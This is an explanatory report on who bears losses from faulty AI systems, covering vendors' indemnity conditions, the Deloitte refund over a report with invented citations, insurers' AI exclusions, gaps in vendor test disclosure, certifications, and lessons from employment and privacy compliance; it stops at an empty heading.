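A customer that wants Microsoft to defend it must show that it met the conditions. This applies even to customers who never changed the default settings, according to the *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (August 2026) from SAMexpert, a firm that covers software licensing.

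OpenAI withdraws its indemnity if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant citation, filtering or safety features. A clause from Google's terms, reproduced in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, similarly excludes customers who disregard, disable or circumvent its filters and source citations. Some of Google's filters are off by default, so a cautious customer might ask whether leaving one off could count as disregarding it.

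These conditions could encourage customers to adopt controls. For example, a compliance officer who can't persuade managers to pay for testing on principle can tell them that they will lose Microsoft's legal protection without a test report. Of the terms discussed here, Microsoft's testing requirement gives deployers the most direct contractual reason to evaluate their own systems. But this is an inference from incentives, and none of these sources measured whether customers test more because of the requirement.

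The incentive is also narrow. Microsoft's required tests check for copied text, so the insurer's assistant could pass all of them and still misread every flood exclusion. A company that uses AI only to summarise its own files has little reason to fear a copyright claim, so losing the indemnity would hardly matter to it.

One condition of OpenAI's indemnity could work against good practice. The indemnity does not apply where the customer modified the output or combined it with other companies' products. On a literal reading, the customer may lose cover if an employee treats the output as a draft and rewrites it, as PwC recommends. Anthropic's exclusion is narrower because it applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the change.

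Conditions can also steer customers towards the vendor's own platform. Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building agents. According to the June edition of SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), customers who connect an outside model to it lose copyright cover for that model's output, unless the model runs in Azure OpenAI and meets the conditions there. Microsoft has a fair reason not to cover a model it can't control, but the rule also gives customers a reason to avoid its competitors.

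### What Accenture tells clients and investors

In its annual filings, a company tells shareholders what might cost it money. Accenture promised clients less risk in its joint announcement with Anthropic, but its 2025 accounts list failed projects and security incidents as dangers to its reputation.

Accenture can honestly make both statements because they address different things. The announcement compares working with Accenture's experts to building the same skills from scratch, while the accounts are about harm to Accenture itself.

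Filings are also cautious by design. Companies with shares listed in the United States must describe their material risks, and shareholders who lose money may sue over a risk the company omitted. US law also gives some protection to forecasts that come with meaningful warnings. Adding a warning has almost no downside for the company, so the lists grow long and include remote possibilities. Even an honest company would therefore sound more worried in its filing than in its brochure, so the difference in tone is not evidence of deception.

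A filing would be stronger evidence if it contained a fact that showed the company's brochure to be false. For example, if a company advertised that its agents never act without approval, but reported a loss that year from an agent that had done so, clients would have good reason to distrust its next brochure.

Filings can also contain facts that clients would want to know but that a company has no reason to include in a sales announcement, such as how much Accenture depends on its partners' technology. Such disclosures are more useful to a client than a general warning about AI.

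### Deloitte's refund to the Australian government

Failed projects are a danger for consultancies, as Deloitte found in 2025. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the firm to review the department's system for penalising welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The department published the 237-page report in July 2025.

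A Deloitte report for the Australian government cited research papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment (Fortune, 2025). Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found about 20 errors, including a made-up book attributed to a professor at the same university. According to ESG Post's *Deloitte to refund Australian government over AI-generated errors in report*, Rudge considered the false quotation particularly serious because the report assessed whether a government department was obeying the law.

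Deloitte did not catch these errors before delivering the report, and the department published it with the errors still in it. Rudge alerted the media. Emails released by the department, DEWR, show that a journalist's enquiry prompted a deputy secretary to demand an answer from Deloitte by the end of the day. Deloitte then confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong. The revised report, published in October, discloses the use of Azure OpenAI.

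Deloitte did not respond when the Associated Press asked whether AI had generated the errors, according to the agency's report in Newsday. Language models are known to invent references, so AI probably caused the errors, but the public statements don't confirm it.

Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee, just over A$97,000 or about 22% of the contract's original value, and taxpayers bore the rest. The size of the refund reflects the payment schedule, and nobody seems to have calculated what the errors cost the department. In October Deloitte (2025) also sent the department's secretary a written apology, on letterhead stating that a scheme under professional standards legislation limits the firm's liability.

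The department's spokesman said that, despite the errors, the substance of the review stood and its recommendations had not changed. A critic quoted in *Deloitte AI report* (2025) replied that nobody could trust recommendations built on a flawed, undisclosed and non-expert method. An argument might be sound without its invented citation, but the department would have to recheck the evidence behind each recommendation to find out.

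The episode is awkward for a firm that sells advice on AI controls. Checking that a reference exists is among the easiest forms of human review. If Deloitte's reviewers missed about 20 such errors in one report, a client should want evidence that its own reviewers do better.

As the deployer, Deloitte would have struggled to pass its loss on to Microsoft, because Microsoft's copyright indemnity covers copied material but not invented material.

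Similar cases followed. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, described a healthcare report for a Canadian province that attributed false studies to real researchers. Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, reported that Western Australia asked for its money back in October 2026 because a report on universities had fake references and wrong sums. Three cases can't show how often this happens, since Deloitte writes many reports and people probably checked them more closely after the first scandal.

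Some clients of Microsoft's own consultants can also expect no more than a refund. Since August 2026, clients without a separate agreement have received the consultants' code, designs and recommendations without any warranty, even if they paid for them. Microsoft promises that the consultants will work with professional care. If they don't, SAMexpert explains, the client has 90 days to complain, and Microsoft will redo the work or refund the price. Microsoft says in its *Summary of Changes* that it updated these terms for clarity and added terms on the customer's responsibility for testing, deploying and maintaining the work.

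### Insurers' exclusions for AI

A deployer that can't recover its loss from a vendor or consultancy may turn to its own insurer, but the law firm Honigman warns that this is becoming less reliable. According to its *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts*, the organisation that writes standard wording for American insurers introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 general liability policies. These exclusions remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. Several large insurers have adopted these or similar exclusions, and some policies for company directors now have optional AI exclusions too.

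These exclusions would matter to a hospital whose AI system contributed to a patient's injury, or to a company whose chatbot libelled somebody. They would make little difference in the burst pipe case, because general liability policies don't usually cover mistakes that cause only financial loss. Cyber policies focus on data breaches and attacks, so they might not cover such mistakes either.

Honigman also warns that most vendors' liability caps apply to their indemnities. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms are exceptions, since they place copyright indemnities outside the cap. But an indemnity is worth only as much as the vendor can pay, and a small vendor's own insurance may exclude the same claims. Honigman recommends asking vendors for proof that their policies cover AI errors, and notes that some insurers now sell separate AI cover, though few companies have bought it.

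Insurers could encourage better controls by charging less to companies that test their systems, as some do for buildings with sprinklers. An exclusion is a cruder incentive that leaves the whole loss with the deployer. This gives the deployer a strong reason to take care, but only if it knows about the exclusion.

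## What vendors disclose about testing when buyers ask

Before signing a contract, a deployer that must bear most of the loss from a faulty AI system has good reason to ask how the vendor tested it. American local governments ask vendors this question on a standard form, and researchers have reviewed 39 of the answers. Vendors explained their products' purpose better than their performance, and more than half gave no performance results.

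### The form and the study

According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, companies hesitated to answer when city staff asked about privacy and data use, and staff in other agencies had the same experience. The form grew out of this problem. About 50 agencies met in November 2023 to start what became the GovAI Coalition, which had more than 850 member agencies by August 2025.

The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* has 23 open-ended questions for vendors. It has spaces for the test data, the performance metrics, the current results on those metrics and the conditions in which the system performs poorly. The coalition also asks whether anyone has studied the system's accuracy or bias and, if so, for the method and results.

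*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 39 forms that vendors had completed by October 2025. The team, mostly from Carnegie Mellon University, also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the forms separately on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties organisation, and settled their disagreements by discussion. A score of one meant little or no relevant information, two meant partial information and three meant specific, detailed information.

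The scores measure how much a vendor disclosed, not the quality of its product. A vendor that tested an excellent system thoroughly but left the box empty would get one point.

### What the vendors wrote

Vendors did best on intended use, but only 16 of the 39 forms got the top score even there. The top score required naming specific tasks as well as uses that were unsuitable or untested, according to *New research*, a techbetter summary by Ravit Dotan, one of the study's authors.

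On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score, ten the middle score and seven the highest. One vendor wrote only that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images". A city that wanted to find potholes in winter would need to know whether any of those images showed snow.

Disclosure about testing was even worse. Of the 39 forms, 21 contained no performance results (one passage in the study implies 22), and 18 of those 21 mentioned a metric but gave no number for it. The other forms contained results, but none described the testing well enough for the top score.

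One vendor of a workplace chatbot got one point for writing that its system "demonstrates high accuracy based on internal validation tests" and customer feedback. Another reported that 79.5% of its chatbot's answers were correct and addressed the question, against a target of 90%. It got two points because it gave a result but no method. A buyer still could not tell whether the questions were hard or resembled anything its own staff would ask.

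None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so a buyer could not run the same test on a competing product.

The pattern extends beyond this form. In *Opening the Book*, Quay-de la Vallee and Thakur (2025) used a longer version of CDT's scale to score what more than 100 educational technology companies had published about their AI products. The average score was 4 out of 16, and intended use was again among the topics that companies covered best. EdReports (2026) found that providers of products for schools often cite research done on an established product before it had AI features. That research can't show whether the AI features help anyone learn.

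The FactSheet sample probably makes vendors as a group look more open than they are, since all those in it had chosen to take part in a transparency scheme. On the other hand, CDT didn't design its scale for this form, and Kuehnert and colleagues had to decide which questions to match with each topic, so another team might have scored a few forms a point higher or lower. Some forms contained no numbers, though, and another team would probably have found the same.

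### Time saved instead of accuracy

The coalition asks for "performance metrics" without defining performance, and several vendors answered with business benefits. One reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time" and wrote that a task now took "around 2–7 minutes". Both examples come from a single form, so they are weak evidence of how common such answers are.

Time saved is worth measuring, and it will matter to a city with too few inspectors, but it doesn't measure accuracy. A tool that writes an inspection report in five minutes and gets the address wrong scores as well on speed as one that gets it right.

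The saving may also shrink once somebody checks the output. Suppose a report used to take 40 minutes and now takes eight, an 80% reduction. If the inspector then needs 15 minutes to compare the draft with her notes, the reduction falls to about 43%. How much checking she needs depends on the tool's error rate, which the vendor left out.

### Why the answers are vague

Agencies hoped to use the document for due diligence, to decide whether a product was good enough for their purposes. Many vendors used it as an advertisement, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. People on both sides also described it as a way to start a conversation.

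The coalition had encouraged the advertising by putting completed forms in a searchable public registry, where a form may be the first thing a customer sees about a product. Its reviewers mainly check that forms are complete, not that the answers are accurate. Not all buyers wanted technical detail. A finance specialist at one agency said they didn't care how the AI worked, only how it solved the problem.

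Vendors can lose sales by being candid in a public registry. An official comparing the two chatbots might prefer "high accuracy" to 79.5%, although only the second vendor has given any evidence. If buyers treated a missing number as a bad sign, vendors with decent results would have a reason to publish them. As long as buyers don't, the safest answer for a vendor is a favourable description without figures.

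Vendors also feared disclosing sensitive information. Public records laws let outsiders request documents from American governments, and one vendor warned that its answers could end up in "your competitor's hands". Others worried about revealing their prompts and fine-tuning methods. Publishing a figure may also carry legal risk if a contract warrants that the product matches its documentation, though the vendors Kuehnert and colleagues quote talk mostly about competitors.

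Some vendors couldn't answer every question. A company that builds a permit assistant on GPT-4 doesn't know what OpenAI trained the model on, and several vendors said so. This explains many of the gaps on training data, but it is a poor excuse for missing performance results. The same company can run 300 old permit applications through its assistant and count the mistakes.

### Whether disclosure improves later

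Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form works better as the start of a conversation than as a test of quality. When one vendor wrote that results "totally depend on the use case", an agency could have described its use case and asked for results on it. A privacy specialist at another agency recalled a vendor that answered as well as it could because it "felt safe in the relationship" and knew that nobody was trying to catch it out. The answer wasn't perfect, but the two sides could improve the system from there.

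This is plausible and fits the vendors' fears about publicity, but the evidence is recollections from people already active in the coalition. Kuehnert and colleagues did not compare a vendor's first form with what that vendor disclosed a year later. A friendly relationship could also make an agency slower to press for an awkward number, and an agency that waits until after signing has less to bargain with.

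Competitive bids leave little time for trust to develop. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes an agency that had to compare bidders' performance before choosing a supplier of translation software. One vendor refused to share the accuracy metric the agency needed, claiming it was proprietary.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that state governments make fact sheets a condition of winning and renewing a contract. That would deal with vendors who don't reply, but would do less about those who write "high accuracy", since they have already given an answer. Kuehnert and colleagues leave open whether forcing vendors to disclose helps, and suggest studying New York City's rules on bias audits, which specify the metrics to use.

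OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, requires federal agencies to put terms on unbiased AI into new contracts for language models. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that vendors must provide information about how they build, train and modify a model. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that the memorandum still lets vendors evaluate themselves.

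### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 attest

Agencies that can't judge a vendor's technical answers often rely on certificates instead, according to Kuehnert and colleagues. Anyone can check whether a vendor holds a certificate, but *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024) argues that technical assessments of AI need experts, and that governments don't have enough of them.

In the experience of the auditor Pierce (*What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, 2026), SOC 2 is the compliance document that business customers ask for most often in sales talks. As arc42's *SOC 2* points out, it is an independent accountant's report on a company's controls rather than a certificate in the strict sense. The accountant always examines security, while availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity are optional. A Type 2 report covers both whether the controls were well designed and whether they worked over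 a period of time.

Suppose a vendor's rule is that staff lose access to customer files on the day they leave the company. For a Type 2 report, the accountant might take a sample of staff who left during the year and check when their accounts were closed. A hospital that sends patient records to the vendor should want to know the result, but the check wouldn't test whether the vendor's AI summarises those records correctly.

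Processing integrity may come closer to a test of the AI, depending on the objectives the vendor sets. Baker Tilly, an accounting firm, defines it as processing that is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised to meet the company's objectives. A vendor could in principle set an objective for correct answers and ask the accountant to examine it. If the objective is only that every request reaches the model and every reply reaches the right customer, a system could meet it while giving wrong answers. A buyer would have to read the report to see whether it includes this category and what the objective was.

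Microsoft and Google hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. ISO lists risk assessment, transparency, data protection and continual improvement among the standard's components. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for assessing risks and follows it. Because the standard applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, it could not practically set error limits for a specific task, such as reading insurance claims.

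An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can cover a single department, according to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*. Amazon's certificate covers how it manages AI across a list of named services, and customers who build on those services don't inherit it, according to AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*.

Sellers of certification describe its value more generously. NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, tells companies that certification can change how others see them, from a risk to a "trusted partner". Other things being equal, a certified vendor is probably a better choice than one with no procedures. It is also more likely to have run proper tests, which a buyer can ask to see.

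The coalition's form correctly puts SOC 2 under data protection. But a buyer who sees two respected names on the form may not notice that the accuracy figure, seven boxes higher up, is missing.

### What a usable test result contains

An Australian government guide, *Questions to ask AI suppliers* (2026), tells buyers to ask how the supplier tested the system for the buyer's type of use, and to look for "evidence of testing, not just assurances". The chatbot vendor's claim of "high accuracy" is an example of an assurance. The table shows how it could be rewritten as evidence, using invented details for a chatbot that answers city employees' questions.

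| Part | What the vendor could have written |
|---|---|
| Task | Answering employees' questions about leave and expenses from the staff handbook |
| Data | 400 questions that employees sent to one city's personnel office in early 2026, none of which the developers had seen |
| Metric | Share of answers that two personnel officers, working separately, both judged correct and complete |
| Result | 352 of 400 (88%), for the version released in June 2026 |
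| Comparison | A keyword search of the handbook found the right answer to 280 of the same questions (70%) |
| Known failures | 30 of the 48 wrong answers went to part-time staff, who asked only 60 of the questions |

The last row shows that the chatbot gave part-time staff a wrong answer half the time, and everyone else a wrong answer about 5% of the time. In a city where part-timers send half the questions, it would be right about 72% of the time, which is barely better than the keyword search if the search works equally well for both groups. A buyer who saw only the headline figure of 88% could not work this out.

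The number of questions also affects how precise a reported score is. A vendor that got 22 out of 25 right could report 88%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%. With the same score on 400 questions, the range is roughly 84% to 91%.

The comparison lets the buyer see whether the product improves on what the buyer already has. The comparison could also be with a competing chatbot or with the personnel officers themselves, who also make mistakes. The version number matters because a result for June's model may not hold for September's. To earn the top score on CDT's scale, the vendor must also state who ran the test and when it will test again.

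The table contains no prompts, code or fine-tuning method, so it would do little to help a competitor copy the product. Vendors' worry about losing a competitive advantage is therefore a weak reason for withholding it. Their worry about looking bad is more realistic, since a rival's sales staff would certainly mention the part-time staff.

The same six parts would work for a system that detects potholes or sorts job applications, though choosing the metric would take more care. A pothole detector can miss a hole or report a shadow as one, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show which mistake it makes. NIST, the American standards agency, similarly suggests that organisations document their metrics, how they split their data between training and testing, and what they did to find errors and limitations.

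### Large private buyers

A bank or an airline should get better answers from vendors than a city government. Public records laws don't generally apply to it, so a vendor can show it test results under a confidentiality agreement. It may also employ people who can interpret the results, and it may be spending enough for the vendor to run a new test on request.

The Data & Trusted AI Alliance, a group of large companies including Mastercard, General Motors and Johnson & Johnson, has also published its own questions for AI vendors. Its members include IBM and Salesforce, which sell AI. Buyers start with a basic set and ask more detailed questions only when the case warrants it, and the guidance includes examples of strong answers. The alliance's announcement quotes companies that like the questions but does not report what vendors disclose in reply.

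The vendors may differ as well. None of the nine vendor employees interviewed for the FactSheet study worked for a company with more than 200 people. Large private buyers often deal with far bigger suppliers, and Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft reported most thoroughly on safety.

The researchers examined 30 widely used AI agents and found no published internal safety results for 25 and no information on outside testing for 23. They also looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent. Two thirds of this information was missing for agents sold as business software, compared with 44% for chat products.

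Business platforms tended to treat safety as compliance and data security. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, lists SOC 2 among the credentials for its Breeze agents and reports that an outside firm tried to break into the product. Staufer and colleagues found neither the method nor the results of that test. So the habit of offering certificates in place of test results extends beyond sales to governments.

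The index covers public information, but large customers can often get more than that, so it can't show what a bank learns in private. Safety tests also differ from tests of accuracy on a customer's task. Nobody seems to have published a study of private questionnaires comparable to the one on the FactSheet.

Whether a buyer can get a missing test result depends on why it is missing. If the vendor has a good result but is keeping it from competitors, a confidentiality agreement should be enough. If the result is poor, a large customer might still get it by refusing to buy without it, but a small firm buying on standard terms probably could not. If the vendor never ran the test, it has no result to disclose. A bank that has promised confidentiality and is still told only that accuracy is high should suspect that the result is poor or doesn't exist, and ask the vendor to run the test on the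 bank's own cases before the bank signs.

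## How professional advice becomes company practice

Advice on AI risk must pass through several steps inside an organisation before it makes anyone safer, and it can fail at any of them. For example, a bank will insist on testing a vendor's product on its own cases only if somebody there knows that it should and has the staff and money to do so. Researchers have barely studied these steps for AI, but they have studied how companies responded to professional advice about dismissing staff and protecting personal data.

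### From a report to a working control

Suppose a consultancy publishes a report recommending that hospitals check AI-written patient summaries for mistakes. For the report to reduce the harm that wrong summaries do to patients, a hospital has to come across it, believe it, and set aside money and staff. The hospital then has to adopt a control, such as having a nurse compare 50 summaries a week with the patients' records, and the control has to work.

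If 80% of hospitals got through each of these five steps, only about a third would end up with fewer harmed patients.

| Step | Evidence that would show it | Evidence on AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer meets the advice | Records of who received and read it | Sellers' client numbers, which show reach but not readership |
| Deployer believes it | Opinions before and after reading it | Surveys of executives' worries, which don't show where the worries came from |
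| Deployer assigns money and staff | Budgets, with the reasons for changes | Executives' own estimates of spending |
| Deployer adopts a control | Inspection of the control in use | Executives' own lists of controls |
| Control changes outcomes | Harms at similar organisations with and without the control | Correlations that size or resources could explain |

Clients can also influence their advisers. McKinsey may write about inaccuracy because its clients already worry about it. A hospital may start checking summaries after making a mistake, or because its insurer requires it. EY's finding that companies have seven of ten controls on average therefore doesn't show that advice from EY or anyone else had any effect.

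A consultancy could find out by giving a random half of 200 clients a detailed guide. A year later, it could count how many clients in each half had adopted the control and how many errors the control had caught. None of the surveys discussed so far included a comparison like this.

*Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) usefully distinguishes between knowing a framework, using it to govern a system, and reducing risk. The study tested NIST's AI Risk Management Framework by having language models play staff dealing with two underwriting systems, a narrow model that scores risk and an assistant built on a language model. Reducing risk proved harder than producing useful governance. That is plausible, but the result is only weak evidence about real companies because simulated employees have no budgets to defend or managers pressing them to launch.

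### The threat of lawsuits over dismissals

In every American state except Montana, an employer can generally dismiss a worker hired for an indefinite period without giving a reason. This rule is called employment at will, and courts have made exceptions to it. Under the implied-contract exception, an employer can create a contract through spoken assurances or expectations raised by a staff handbook (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2001). A worker whose handbook promised dismissal only for good cause might therefore be able to sue.

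Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger (1992), in *Professional Construction of Law*, compared how articles in personnel and law journals described this danger with the actual risk, which they estimated from published court cases in six states. They found a "striking disparity", with the professions presenting a much greater threat than the cases supported.

Advice from outside their study illustrates how advisers could describe the threat of lawsuits from dismissed employees. In *Ending Employment Properly* (1989), a lawyer told Crouch that employees had an 86% chance of winning if their case reached a jury, and that the average award in California jury trials was $647,000. *New Developments in Wrongful Discharge*, a management article, gave lower figures of about 75% and $300,000, but warned that "the deck seems to be stacked" in favour of the dismissed employee.

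Such figures can be correct and still mislead, because few dismissals reach a jury. The same lawyer estimated that 25,000 cases were pending nationally. The United States had more than 100 million employees at the time, so there was fewer than one pending case for every 4,000 employees.

Averages can also make a typical award look larger than it is. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank that called the costs of these lawsuits "staggering", cites a study in which the average award was $486,812 but the median was $124,150. A few very large awards pulled the average up to almost four times the median.

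James Dertouzos and Lynn Karoly of the research organisation RAND put the direct cost of wrongful-discharge law at about $100 per dismissal, or $10 per employee. Estlund (2002) explains in *How Wrong Are Employees About Their Rights, and Why Does It Matter?* that this included legal fees, judgments and settlements. The average could be this low even with very large awards, if they were rare. For example, one award of $647,000 for every 6,500 dismissals would by itself cost about $100 per dismissal.

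The court cases in the 1992 study probably understate the threat somewhat, since employers settle many disputes privately and courts don't publish every judgment. RAND's figure is a useful check because it includes settlements, and it suggests the typical cost was small.

Estlund, drawing on Edelman's work, explains that personnel professionals had an interest in making the threat of lawsuits look large, because much of their value to employers lay in preventing them. A rare, huge verdict against another company supported their warnings. If their own company was never sued, they could credit the precautions. They need not have been dishonest, since a lawyer who spends every day with employers facing lawsuits can easily overestimate how many employers face them.

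### How employers responded

Dertouzos and Karoly concluded that employers chose the size of their workforces as if the legal cost were a hundred times its actual level, equivalent to a 10% rise in wages. Estlund warns that this estimate may be much too high, but points out that employers would still have overreacted even if the true multiple were ten.

Later research found a smaller but real effect on jobs. Autor, Donohue and Schwab, in *The Cost of Wrongful Discharge Laws* (2006), compared states that adopted the exceptions at different times, and found that the implied-contract exception reduced employment by 0.8% to 1.7%. Investors seem to have worried too. Abraham (2004), in *An empirical assessment of employment‐at‐will*, found that returns on the shares of a sample of California companies fell after three rulings that made it easier to sue, and rose after a later ruling that limited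 such claims. (Abraham was one of the authors of the 1992 study.)

These findings are a reason not to dismiss the professionals' warnings as invention. RAND's $100 figure leaves out the time managers spend documenting a dismissal and the cost of keeping a poor worker longer. But the findings don't show that the warnings were accurate, because an employer who overestimates the danger will also hire fewer people, and investors could have believed the same exaggerated figures.

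Personnel professionals promoted two remedies. One was a disclaimer, often in the staff handbook, stating that the company could dismiss anyone at any time. The other was an internal grievance procedure, which usually gave employees a hearing but no promise that the company would dismiss them only for good cause.

A prominent disclaimer gave employers fairly reliable protection against implied-contract claims, but it did little to inform employees. Estlund cites research by Pauline Kim, who asked workers whether an employer could legally dismiss someone to hire a cheaper replacement. Of those who wrongly thought it illegal, three quarters still thought so after reading a disclaimer. A notice that a chatbot makes mistakes might similarly protect the company that displays it without persuading customers to check the answers. Nobody has shown, however, that the two kinds of notice work alike.

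The grievance procedures probably did more good. Estlund argues that relatively few employees benefited directly from wrongful-discharge law, while many more benefited from the precautions it led employers to take. An exaggerated warning can therefore lead to a useful control. It can also do harm if, for example, employers respond by hiring fewer people or replacing permanent staff with temporary workers. Advisers recommended the procedures partly as a way to reduce lawsuits, but it was unclear whether they did.

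Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, found that employers with more staff, closer links to the public sector and more specialised personnel departments were faster to introduce grievance procedures for non-union employees. Edelman attributes this to their greater exposure to public expectations of fair treatment after the civil rights laws of the 1960s. If AI controls spread in the same way, a large, well-known retailer will adopt them before a small lender, even if the lender's AI system can do more damage.

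### Legal endogeneity and symbolic compliance

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, also developed the theory of legal endogeneity, which holds that organisations' own compliance practices come to define what the law requires of them. Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, summarises her account of American employment discrimination law in six stages:

1. Congress passes a vague law. The Civil Rights Act bans discrimination at work without defining it or explaining how an employer can show that it has complied.
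2. Lawyers and personnel managers interpret the law for employers, largely as a risk of lawsuits.
3. Employers set up policies, training and complaint offices, which spread as professionals copy each other.
4. Staff in these offices decide what the law means in daily practice, with the company's interests in mind.
5. The company uses its procedures to resist complaints, and employees start to regard the procedures as proof of fairness.
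6. Courts accept the procedures as evidence that the company obeyed the law.

In the last stage, judges first mention that a company has a complaint procedure, then treat the procedure as relevant, and finally treat its existence as enough. In 1998, the Supreme Court gave employers a possible defence against sexual harassment claims. The employer had to show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the available procedures. The rule is sensible if judges examine how well the procedures work, but much less so if they check only that procedures exist.

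Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger argue in *The endogeneity of legal regulation* (1999) that courts tend to recognise company procedures that resemble the legal system's own. A grievance hearing, for example, is much like a trial. According to Estlund, personnel professionals told employers that fair internal procedures would count in their favour in court, even though no legal doctrine yet supported this. The courts later partly accepted it, especially on harassment. If Edelman and colleagues are right, the advice became more accurate partly because so many employers had followed it.

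Symbolic compliance means policies, training and paperwork that show attention to a rule without changing the conduct it addresses. A complaint office that rejects every complaint is an example. An office that looks the same in another company might overturn unfair decisions every month, so an outsider needs to know what happens to the complaints to tell the two apart.

### Privacy professionals and their paperwork

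Waldman argues that privacy law is going through the same six stages. He attended conferences for privacy professionals, interviewed them along with lawyers, engineers and software vendors, and ran a survey. He also followed webinars and trade journals to see how privacy professionals talked among themselves.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is meant to protect people from misuse of their data, but Waldman found that training and professional advice often focused on the company's own risk of fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. The professionals he asked about this knew the GDPR was concerned with risks to individuals, but one lawyer said many of the programmes he had seen were based more on risks to the organisation.

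Eleven of 13 compliance professionals agreed with an executive who said, "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us." A former Google employee recalled a manager saying that the privacy team had "checked the boxes", so the work could go ahead.

Even outside checks could rest on a company's own account. Under a 2011 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, Google had to obtain regular independent assessments of its privacy programme. Waldman found that the first report cited Google's own statements to support its conclusions. But the public version was redacted, so the assessor may have seen evidence that readers can't see.

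The IAPP listed 51 privacy technology vendors in 2017 and 192 in 2018, the year the GDPR took effect. Many advertised their products as a way to prepare for audits. A product that cuts preparation from three weeks to three days may be worth buying, but it doesn't reduce the amount of personal data a company collects.

Waldman's interviews show that some professionals saw their work as protecting the company, but not how common this view was. The 11 people who kept records in case "someone comes after us" may also have protected customers well. The GDPR requires many of these records, so a careful company would keep them too. A stronger test would compare how much data companies with similar paperwork collected, how often they shared it and how quickly they deleted it.

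### Evidence that privacy programmes do some good

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers and reached a more favourable view. According to Waldman's summary, these officers treated the law as a minimum, and several described themselves as stewards of their customers' data. The researchers chose people whom others in the field recognised as leaders, so the interviews are better evidence of what a good privacy office can aim for than of what a typical one achieves.

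A sincere privacy officer may also have little influence on a product. In earlier interviews, Waldman found that some engineers had a narrower idea of privacy than privacy officers did and often made decisions case by case, prioritising speed and efficiency. Researchers could therefore get opposite impressions of the same company from its privacy officer and its engineers.

Practitioners have good reasons for some of the habits Waldman criticises. Checklists help busy staff remember their duties. Talking about the company's risk can get an executive to listen, especially when a fine can reach 4% of global revenue. A former chief privacy officer told Waldman that pushing the chief executive too far could get the privacy office excluded from important decisions. Another said that clearer rules would make it easier to persuade executives that the company had no choice.

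Waldman accepts that many companies' privacy structures restrain abusive uses of data, and that legal endogeneity is still incomplete in privacy law. He and his critics therefore disagree mainly about how often these structures fail, and settling that would take evidence about data use.

### What the two cases suggest about AI

The dismissal case suggests that advisers on AI will exaggerate threats, and the privacy case suggests that deployers will adopt visible but weak controls. Both could happen at the same company. Suppose a bank's board reads EY's claim that 99% of large companies have lost money through AI-related risks, and wants to see action within three months. The bank can write principles, train 5,000 employees and appoint a committee in that time. It would learn more by asking experienced staff to reassess 200 rejected loan applications, but they might find 30 mistakes that the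 board would have to explain.

Stanford's surveys with McKinsey and Accenture found that responsible AI policies were spreading quickly while operational work, such as adversarial testing, lagged behind. This gap could be a sign of symbolic compliance, but an honest company could show the same gap in its first year because writing a policy takes less time than building a test. Checking the same companies two years later would help to distinguish the two explanations. Maturity scores could widen the gap by rewarding controls that are easy to report.

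It is harder to show that advisers exaggerate AI threats. Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger could compare the journals with court cases, but there is no equivalent count of AI failures. The surveys put the share of affected organisations anywhere from 8% to 99% because they measured different things. Advisers may also understate some dangers. The experts in the MIT study worried about several risks that consultancies rarely mention, including races between AI developers. So sellers might exaggerate the client's likely losses and still say too little about harm to other people.

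### Where AI differs

The lawyers and personnel managers who warned about wrongful-discharge suits had little to gain from employers dismissing more people. Many AI advisers, by contrast, also install the technology they warn about, and they would lose the installation fee if a warning scared a hospital into stopping its project.

AI also changes faster than employment law. An employer could write a disclaimer in 1990 and still rely on it in 1995, unless a court changed the rules. A hospital that tested its summary tool in June may have to test it again in September because the vendor has replaced the model. If nobody repeats the test, the June report may still satisfy an auditor. Rapid change also gives advisers legitimate reasons to issue new warnings, which makes it harder for clients to recognise an exaggerated one.

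However, deployers can test many AI controls more easily than an employer can measure how fair its dismissals are. The hospital could insert 20 mistakes into summaries, keep them out of patients' records, and count how many its nurses find. If they find 18, the review is probably worth paying for, but if they find four, it misses most mistakes even though it looks good in a policy document.

Private contracts may also define adequate AI controls before the courts do. Microsoft already requires some customers to keep a test report to qualify for its copyright indemnity. Insurers and large customers could start accepting a certificate or written policy as proof of care, and regulators could do the same when applying the EU AI Act. Whether this would improve safety depends on what the document must contain.

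### Where governance staff get their templates and budgets

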